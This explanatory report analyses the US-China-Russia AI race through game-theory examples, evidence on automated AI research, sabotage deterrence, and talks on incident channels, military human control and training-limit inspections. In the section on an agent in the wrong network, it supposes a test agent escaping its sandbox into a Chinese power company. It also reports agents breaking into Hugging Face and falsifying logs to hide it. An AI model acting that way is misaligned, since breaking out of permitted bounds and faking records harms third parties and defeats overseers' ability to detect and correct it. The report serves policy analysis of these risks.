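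The risk is also likely to be higher than in the 2013 model, where only the winner can cause a disaster. American and Chinese companies both release new AI models every few months, so either country could cause one. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states take fewer precautions when more than one of them could cause a disaster, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. A weak competitor may matter less. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard that is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

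### A worked example

A simpler example shows how the purpose of AI changes the decision. It is only illustrative, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose that two states are racing to develop AI, which is worth 100 to a state that gets all its benefits. A share of that value, w, goes only to the winner and is called the winner-only share. Each state gets the rest, 100(1 − w), in full whoever wins, as it would the benefit of a published cure. Each state can develop AI slowly or fast. If both choose the same speed, they have even odds of winning. If only one goes fast, it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Each state that goes fast adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, which would leave both with nothing.

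If w is 0.8, each state gets 20 whoever wins, and they compete for the other 80. When both go slowly, each can expect 20 plus half of 80, or 60. A state that goes fast alone can expect 20 plus 80 per cent of 80, or 84, but a 10 per cent chance of losing everything lowers that to 75.6.

| Choices | w = 0.8 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 60 each | 90 each |
| One fast, one slow | 75.6 for the fast state, 32.4 for the slow one | 86.4 for the fast state, 75.6 for the slow one |
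| Both fast | 48 each | 72 each |

When w is 0.8, a state does better by going fast whatever the other state does. It gets 75.6 instead of 60 if the other goes slowly, and 48 instead of 32.4 if the other goes fast. Both states therefore race and get 48 each, although they would get 60 each if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When w is 0.2, a state does better by going slowly whatever the other does, so neither races.

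Against a slow rival, a state expects 100 − 50w if it goes slowly and 90 − 18w if it goes fast. Going fast is better when 32w is more than 10, so the threshold for w is 10/32, or about 0.31. Against a fast rival, the two figures are 90 − 72w and 80 − 40w, which give the same threshold.

The threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions. If a state that goes fast alone wins only 60 per cent of the time, w must exceed 0.71 for racing to be worthwhile. If each fast state adds only 1 percentage point of risk instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 0.03, and almost any use of AI would justify a race. Two leaders who agree about what AI is for can still disagree about racing if one thinks racing is dangerous and the other doesn't.

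In the example, a disaster is also no worse than getting nothing. If each state instead loses 100 in a disaster, the threshold doubles to about 0.63. If each loses more than 220, a state is never better off racing, even when the winner takes everything.

### The winner-only share of each use

Little of the benefit of domestic surveillance depends on having better AI than other countries. Police in Hangzhou can find a fugitive just as easily if Moscow has better cameras. A government that wants AI for this purpose needs software that is good enough, and it can buy or copy what it lacks.

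Some things could raise the share. Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts in China also help companies develop commercial products and export, and companies compete for foreign customers. Spying abroad is more competitive than watching one's own citizens, because the other side is trying to hide. A government that censors its chatbots also can't let them fall too far behind foreign ones, or people will look for ways around the ban on those. But this is a reason to stay fairly close to the frontier, which a state can do without leading.

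Scientific discoveries spread, so the country that makes one probably also keeps only a small share of its value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948, while consumers got nearly all the rest. His estimate is of how companies and their customers split the value, not how countries do, but the customers often include foreigners. Google DeepMind put AlphaFold's predicted protein structures online for free, and a Russian biologist can use them as easily as a British one.

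The incentive to race is stronger when a scientific discovery helps to make weapons or ends a dependence on a rival. The American project to separate rare earths with AI-designed molecules is valuable partly because China dominates the processing of these metals. If China had the same molecules first, America would gain much less. The Genesis Mission's work on weapons components counts as a military use, although the same department pays for it.

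Economic adoption has a low share for similar reasons, since a factory in Ohio doesn't lose its productivity gains when one in Shenzhen makes the same gains. The exception is the business of selling AI, where a few companies may set the standards and take most of the profit. Winning that business is the goal of Trump's AI Action Plan. An American government that cares most about its AI companies' profits will have a much higher w than one that cares about the factories using their products.

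Military uses make up the largest share of AI uses in service today, because only relative strength counts. In the worst case, the loser ends up worse off than if neither side had built any new weapons.

A military lead isn't always worth much, because nuclear powers can deter an attack even by a stronger enemy. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that to gain a decisive military advantage, a state would need AI that stopped its rival from credibly threatening nuclear retaliation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts worry an advanced AI could find missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome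 them. If he is right, AI could still decide smaller wars, but a lead in it would not let one nuclear power dominate another.

A military lead can also be short-lived. In Ukraine, each side recovers the other's drones and copies what works. An army can compete hard over drones even if its government has no reason to hurry towards AGI.

Automated AI research could give the leader a larger share of the benefit than any other use, if it lets a small lead grow until nobody can catch up. Some of the benefit still spreads to rivals, because laboratories sell their coding agents. A Chinese developer who gets around the restrictions can use an American model to improve a Chinese one. The leader's share would rise if American companies kept their best models for their own researchers.

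Governments rarely want AI for a single purpose, and a general model serves many. Suppose a government expects 75 per cent of AI's value to come from science and the economy, with a w of 0.1, and 25 per cent from military use, with a w of 0.9. The overall w is 0.30, just under the threshold in the example. If the military share rises to 30 per cent, w becomes 0.34 and the government should race. Because AI is dual use, a fairly small military purpose can turn a mostly civilian programme into a race. An outsider who sees a rival building data centres for science can't be sure which side of the threshold the rival is on.

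### Do leads in AI research compound?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects many of the figures that the laboratories published in 2026 about AI doing AI research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Staff surveyed for Mythos Preview's system card said the model made them about four times as productive. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

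These figures all come from companies that gain when investors think AI is improving quickly. Some also measure the wrong thing, since more lines of code don't necessarily mean more discoveries. OpenAI's share may still be small despite rising 100-fold in six months, because a share can't exceed 100 per cent and so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools but thought the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Current tools are much better, so the slowdown probably no longer applies, but the experiment is still a good reason to doubt the fourfold figure.

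Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to raise research productivity for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. On past trends, making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on Epoch AI's combined capability measure by about 6.5 points. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so the economists assumed that a given percentage increase in effort yields about the same percentage increase in efficiency. For the process to sustain itself, a 6.5-point gain must therefore make research at least 2.7 times as productive, or about 15 per cent more productive per point.

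The actual figure seems to be lower than 15 per cent a point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If AI had no effect on productivity at the start and quadrupled it by the end, each point added about 9 per cent. Reaching 15 per cent would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4 per cent.

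They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, because the effect of each point has been growing. But their calculation is rough, since there is almost no direct evidence on how much a more capable model increases research effort.

Several bottlenecks could also slow progress. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and an AI that proposes ten times as many experiments doesn't help much if the chips can run only twice as many. AI may speed up one part of the work, such as writing efficient code, while the parts it can't do still hold up the rest. It may also improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and slowly elsewhere. And each improvement has to go through testing, training and deployment before it helps anyone build the next model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model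 and notes that only part of the potential gain may remain after these steps.

On present evidence, a lead doesn't grow without limit. Katzke and Futerman argue that when progress is gradual, it spreads across borders and other states keep up. But if progress speeds up, a country can fall further behind even when its delay stays the same. At the current pace, a country eight months behind trails by about nine points on Epoch's score. At twice that pace, it would trail by nearly 19. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if acceleration became self-sustaining, small differences in skill between companies or states could turn into large differences in power.

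If chips are the main bottleneck, American export controls matter more, because a country with more chips could get more out of the same AI researchers. Beijing would have good reason to see the controls as an attempt to win the race.

### Race, restrain or threaten sabotage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in 2024. He wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the same year that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". People who hold this view think w is close to 1 and that China will race whatever America does. The example supports them on those assumptions, because when w is 1, a state that races against a fast rival expects 40 and one that holds back expects 18.

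The incentive to race then depends on what China would do. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. A state still gains by racing against a slow rival, but only until the rival speeds up in response, which leaves both worse off than before. Rendall and colleagues also point out that America might lose the race and that spies could make any lead short-lived.

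Katzke and Futerman accept the advocates' assumption that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and argue that this makes racing a mistake. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. An AI that could defeat a great power's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. The sudden leap in capability needed for a decisive advantage would make control hardest. If the makers did keep control, a handful of Americans would have enough power to overthrow their democracy.

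Katzke and Futerman describe the race to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if the other shows restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. This threshold is low because Katzke and Futerman chose payoffs that make cooperation very attractive. They also admit that a government can rationally race if it thinks that holding back is more dangerous. For example, the United States might believe that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, but that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it.

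A small change also turns the worked example into a trust dilemma. Suppose the first fast state adds 10 points of risk but the second adds only 5, perhaps because the first has already caused most of the danger. A state facing a slow rival still needs a w above 0.31 to race, but a state facing a fast rival now needs only about 0.17. If both states have a w between those values, they will both go slowly if they trust each other and both race if they don't.

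Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a more detailed model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They assumed that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. Suppose two equally capable states are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. If the winner takes everything, each state will keep to a joint pause when a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the winner's advantage is only 70 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.8 times. But a state will pause while its rival races only if a catastrophe is about nine times as bad in the first case and six in the second. Between the thresholds for a joint pause and a unilateral one, the outcome depends on trust. The work has not been peer reviewed, and two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.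 This affiliation does not affect the validity of the formulas, but it is a reason to be more careful with the 15 per cent figure.

Another way to discourage racing is to reduce the harm of losing. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one risky kind of technology. In the worked example, sharing lowers w, so modest sharing would stop the race if w is just above the threshold.

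In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that if a state sees a rival close to dominance through AI, it will sabotage the rival's project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those fail, by attacking power supplies or data centres. If every state knows this, none has much reason to rush. In the worked example, the threat of sabotage makes speed less useful. If sabotage cut the fast state's chance of winning from 80 to 60 per cent, the threshold would rise to 0.71.

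Three analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, replied that the nuclear comparison was misleading. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an obvious attack, whereas a state sabotaging an AI project would have to act earlier, on uncertain intelligence about a project that might look like ordinary commercial work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, also doubted that a state could reliably detect such a project in time or know how much progress should trigger an attack. Sabotage might only delay developers, who can spread their computing over many sites, protect it or keep copies of their models. Bombing a country's power stations may well lead it to retaliate.

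These objections give strong reasons to doubt that sabotage would work as a stable system, but weaker reasons to doubt that states would try it, because a frightened government might attack even if the attack was unlikely to succeed. That possibility makes racing more dangerous than it is in the example, which leaves out war.

### Why beliefs about the prize matter more than the prize

Leaders have to decide whether to race before anyone knows how much of AI's value will go to the winner (w), so they can act only on what they believe w to be. In the example, if the true w is 0.2 but both leaders think it is 0.8, they will race, and each state will get 72 when it could have had 90. If the true w is 0.8 but both think it is 0.2, they will not race, and each state will get 60, which is more than the 48 it would get if both leaders knew the true w and raced.

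But it is risky for either leader to underestimate w if the other does not. A state that goes slowly because it wrongly thinks w is low gets 32.4 if its rival races. If a leader thinks w is either 0.2 or 0.8, racing is better on average when the leader gives the higher figure a probability of more than about 19 per cent. A leader who thinks AI will probably spread like electricity could therefore still decide to race.

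A rival sees only that a country is racing and may conclude that its leader is sure the winner takes everything. The commentary *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that hedging seems reasonable to the state that does it and aggressive to others. Two governments that both doubt AI will be decisive could therefore frighten each other into a race, a security dilemma. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins implies a w close to 1, whereas Putin's current claim that nobody can monopolise AI implies a low one. Chinese officials who take Trump at his word should expect America to race even if they think he is wrong about the technology.

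Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, argues that talk of a race can create one. He and Stephen Cave warned in a 2018 paper that talk of an AI race was dangerous even if no race was under way. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first, and that Americans who claimed otherwise were making such an effort more likely. The missile race of the late 1950s supports his argument, because the Americans built up their forces against a Soviet lead that did not exist.

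His argument doesn't explain everything. Chinese companies say they want AGI, and some would probably pursue it even if American politicians never mentioned a race. Beijing has also reacted to American actions such as the chip controls, which would have hurt China however Washington had described them. But the controls came partly from the belief that a lead in AI would matter a great deal.

Many of the people best placed to inform leaders about w benefit from a high estimate. A company can argue for lighter regulation and faster permits by saying that the winner will take everything, and a defence ministry can use the same claim to ask for a larger budget. Leaders also learn little from winning the race. If the rival would never have used its lead, or would soon have lost it, the winner may never find out and will probably conclude that the race was necessary.

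## Can the three powers agree on limits while each wants to lead?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have not published any limit on how powerful their models may become, and Russia takes no part in the talks. The source for their broadest reported understanding, that people should stay involved in military decisions, is a television interview with the American treasury secretary.

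### From Lima to Washington

Official U.S.-China talks on AI go back to November 2023, when President Biden met Xi near San Francisco, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Officials held their first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House and the State Department treated the talks as a way to manage technical risks, while China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

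Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise is narrow, because AI may still help to detect missiles and advise leaders, and its mistakes could give a president a false warning of attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Under the Lima promise, a person would still have to judge such a warning, but the promise sets no minimum for how much time or independent information that person must have.

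After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said that he and Xi had agreed on talks about AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese spokesman talked about governance and human progress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, describing a "protocol" to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a similar gap in how the two governments described the whole summit. Both claimed to have achieved stability, but they meant different things by it.

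In September the US and Chinese governments published closely matching texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), called the technology AI instead. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording" on the new name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

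Using two names could cause practical trouble if Washington adopts a narrow federal definition of SI. An accident involving the small model on a drone might then be an AI incident in Beijing but not an SI incident in Washington. Even with a single name, it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out.

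### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). VOA noted that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described their understanding on military AI in two ways, according to The Straits Times. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Under the first version, a person must take part in every strike that AI guides. Under the second, an army could still let a drone decide by itself to attack a lorry. He did not say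 in either version what the person has to do, so an officer who approves an offensive but leaves the targets to software would count as involved.

China's account is different. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi was making a proposal, and the quoted words don't mention weapons, so they are compatible with Bessent's account but don't confirm it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding.

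Trump's "joint guardrails" have even less substance, because he announced them without any details. The Lima promise covered far less than what Bessent described from Shenzhen, but both governments put it in writing. If Bessent is right, the promise of human control now extends from nuclear weapons to all major military operations, but no published Chinese text requires generals to maintain that control.

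By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. They may spend much of it on trade, since their tariff truce expires on 10 January.

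### Russia and the three-way meeting

Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen later on 19 November, the first time all three had met. The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) is the American version of their agreement. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that Russia and China published similar versions, which differ mainly in the order in which they list the countries. The declaration's four points concern nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

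None of these points is about AI. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*, a longer Chinese account that also covers Xi's remarks at the meeting, doesn't mention AI either. Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, reported that the three leaders promised to cooperate on AI, but the other accounts don't support this. He may have been thinking of the separate talks between Trump and Xi.

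Russia's absence from the AI talks matters more for some limits than for others. The United States and China could restrict frontier training without Russia, which has too few chips to take advantage of their restraint. A rule on human control of weapons would be weakened more by Russia's absence, because the Russian army is fighting a large war and has strong reasons to automate its attacks. American and Chinese commanders would ask why they should accept a restriction that Russian commanders don't.

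An incident channel without Russia also has a gap, because an escaped agent could enter a Russian network as easily as a Chinese one, and Russian hackers using American models could make a Russian attack on China look like an American one. Washington and Moscow have an older channel. In 2013 they agreed that their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange messages about missiles, could also handle questions about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this link in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the presidential election. The message got through, but the hacking had already taken place.

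Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that the three leaders promised nuclear talks but set no timetable. Those talks would be a natural place to ask Russia for the Lima commitment. Russia inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, designed to order retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker makes the final decision, so Russia might be able to accept the commitment without changing anything.

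### An agent in the wrong network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills in a closed network. The network is misconfigured, so the agent reaches the internet and breaks into a Chinese power company's computers. Something similar happened in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reported, citing Reuters.

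If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese systems, Chinese engineers would see stolen passwords, altered logs and traffic from American servers, and an attack by an American intelligence agency might look the same. Beijing would need to know whether a person had ordered the intrusion, whether the agent was still running, what it had copied or changed, and how to lock it out. Washington would need to know which company owned the agent, how it had escaped and what the Chinese engineers had found. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

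Washington can't warn anyone about an incident it hasn't heard of. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company made it public on the 16th. OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that both governments would first need rules that make AI companies report serious incidents at home. Some rules exist, but their deadlines differ widely. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while Chinese rules give most network operators four hours to report a serious breach. With those deadlines, Beijing could learn of a break-in like this one two weeks before any American official did.

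A quick warning would be evidence of an accident, because an attacker rarely tells the victim where to look. To use invented numbers, suppose Beijing at first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely, and expects Washington to send a warning after 60 per cent of accidents and a false one after 5 per cent of attacks. Beijing's estimate of the probability of an attack would then fall to about 8 per cent if a warning came and rise to about 70 per cent if none did. This makes the channel itself risky, because once Beijing expects warnings, silence suggests an attack, even if the American company just hasn't noticed that its agent got out. An early message that says "we don't know yet" would therefore be worth sending.

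The two governments also have to decide what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If they set the threshold much lower, officials could receive so many notices about agents probing websites that they stop reading them. But under Chan's threshold, the agent in the power company's network might not count until it caused a blackout, when a warning would be much less useful. A sensible definition would probably include any unauthorised entry into critical infrastructure, even if it causes no damage.

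A crisis channel also depends on someone answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The United States and China agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News, but an AI channel would also need technical staff available at all hours who can read log files. Both sides would have to share sensitive information too. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese system by accident, Washington might have to reveal how the agent works to prove it was an accident, and Beijing would have to reveal how it detected the agent. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well each side protects what it learns.

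### Limits that need inspectors

Human control of weapons is much harder to check than an incident channel, which governments can test by using it. After the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could verify the destruction of 2,692 missiles, but no inspector can count human decisions in the same way. A drone that waits for its pilot's approval might start choosing its own targets after a software update, with no visible change to the drone. An army could keep a tamper-proof record of who approved each strike, but it would have to show the record to its rival, including how it finds its targets.

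The Lima promise is easier to keep, even without inspectors, because no president wants software to start a nuclear war. With drones, armies have a reason to let software decide, because a drone that waits for permission over a jammed link may fail. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington research organisation, told VOA that China's army wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its enemies. A rule that slows officers down works against that aim. Liao also warned that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

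A limit on frontier training would need the most intrusive checks. The two governments would have to agree on a maximum, probably for the number of calculations used in training, because nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. Each would have to declare its chips and let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, so that inspectors could compare it with the developer's training records.

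Inspectors could detect secret use of declared chips by checking a small sample. Suppose a country declares two million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 and secretly uses 100,000 of them, enough to match the computation behind xAI's Grok 4 in about five months. If inspectors examine 100 chips at random, the probability that they miss all the secretly used ones is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. However, if the country keeps the 100,000 in a building it never declared, inspectors could examine every declared chip and find nothing. They would have to track chips from the factory onwards, which smuggling and China's growing production of its own chips make harder.

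The limit would also have to fall over time. If developers keep tripling training efficiency every year, a model that takes 900 units of computation to train today will take 300 next year and 100 the year after. The two governments would need to keep renegotiating the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller training runs.

### Can cooperation survive the competition?

Chan thinks a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Former White House official Chris McGuire said September's modest results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, VOA reported. A training limit would also suit the United States better than China, which would be agreeing to stay roughly eight months behind. China would probably ask for an end to American chip controls in return, but Washington sees those controls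 as a way to protect its lead. Still, Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk.

Each side also doubts the other's motives. In July, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway, according to Asia Times (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States did restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres.

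A promise is easy to make when nobody can check it. The three leaders' declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" repeats a statement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in 1985. Mint points out that the original helped prepare the way for two major treaties, in 1987 and 1991. But the five established nuclear powers, including these three, issued the same statement in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Because the statement has preceded both disarmament and war, it is a poor guide to which will follow this time. The treaties were valuable because they set numerical limits and let inspectors check them.

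Supporters of the talks reply that governments can manage shared dangers while still competing. Bessent said that human involvement in military operations has "nothing to do with competition". The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea is a good precedent. Their warships had been harassing and sometimes colliding with each other, so the two navies agreed on signals and rules of behaviour and met regularly to discuss problems. Neither gave up any ships, and they remained rivals until the Soviet Union collapsed. An AI incident channel would similarly place no limits on either country's models, and neither would fall behind by avoiding a conflict over an accident. The July attack even led to some unplanned cooperation, since an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agents, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at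 a Beijing university.

The reply is convincing for incidents but weaker for some other dangers that both governments say they share. A strict version of Bessent's protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors would hurt Chinese developers more than American companies that sell access to closed models. Anyone, including a criminal or a terrorist, can download an open model, and many of the best open models are Chinese. Beijing could therefore reasonably suspect Washington of using safety to protect its lead. Exchanging test methods should be easier. A test of whether an agent stays inside its permitted network would help both countries and reveal little about how to build a better agent, as long as neither has to share its own model's results.
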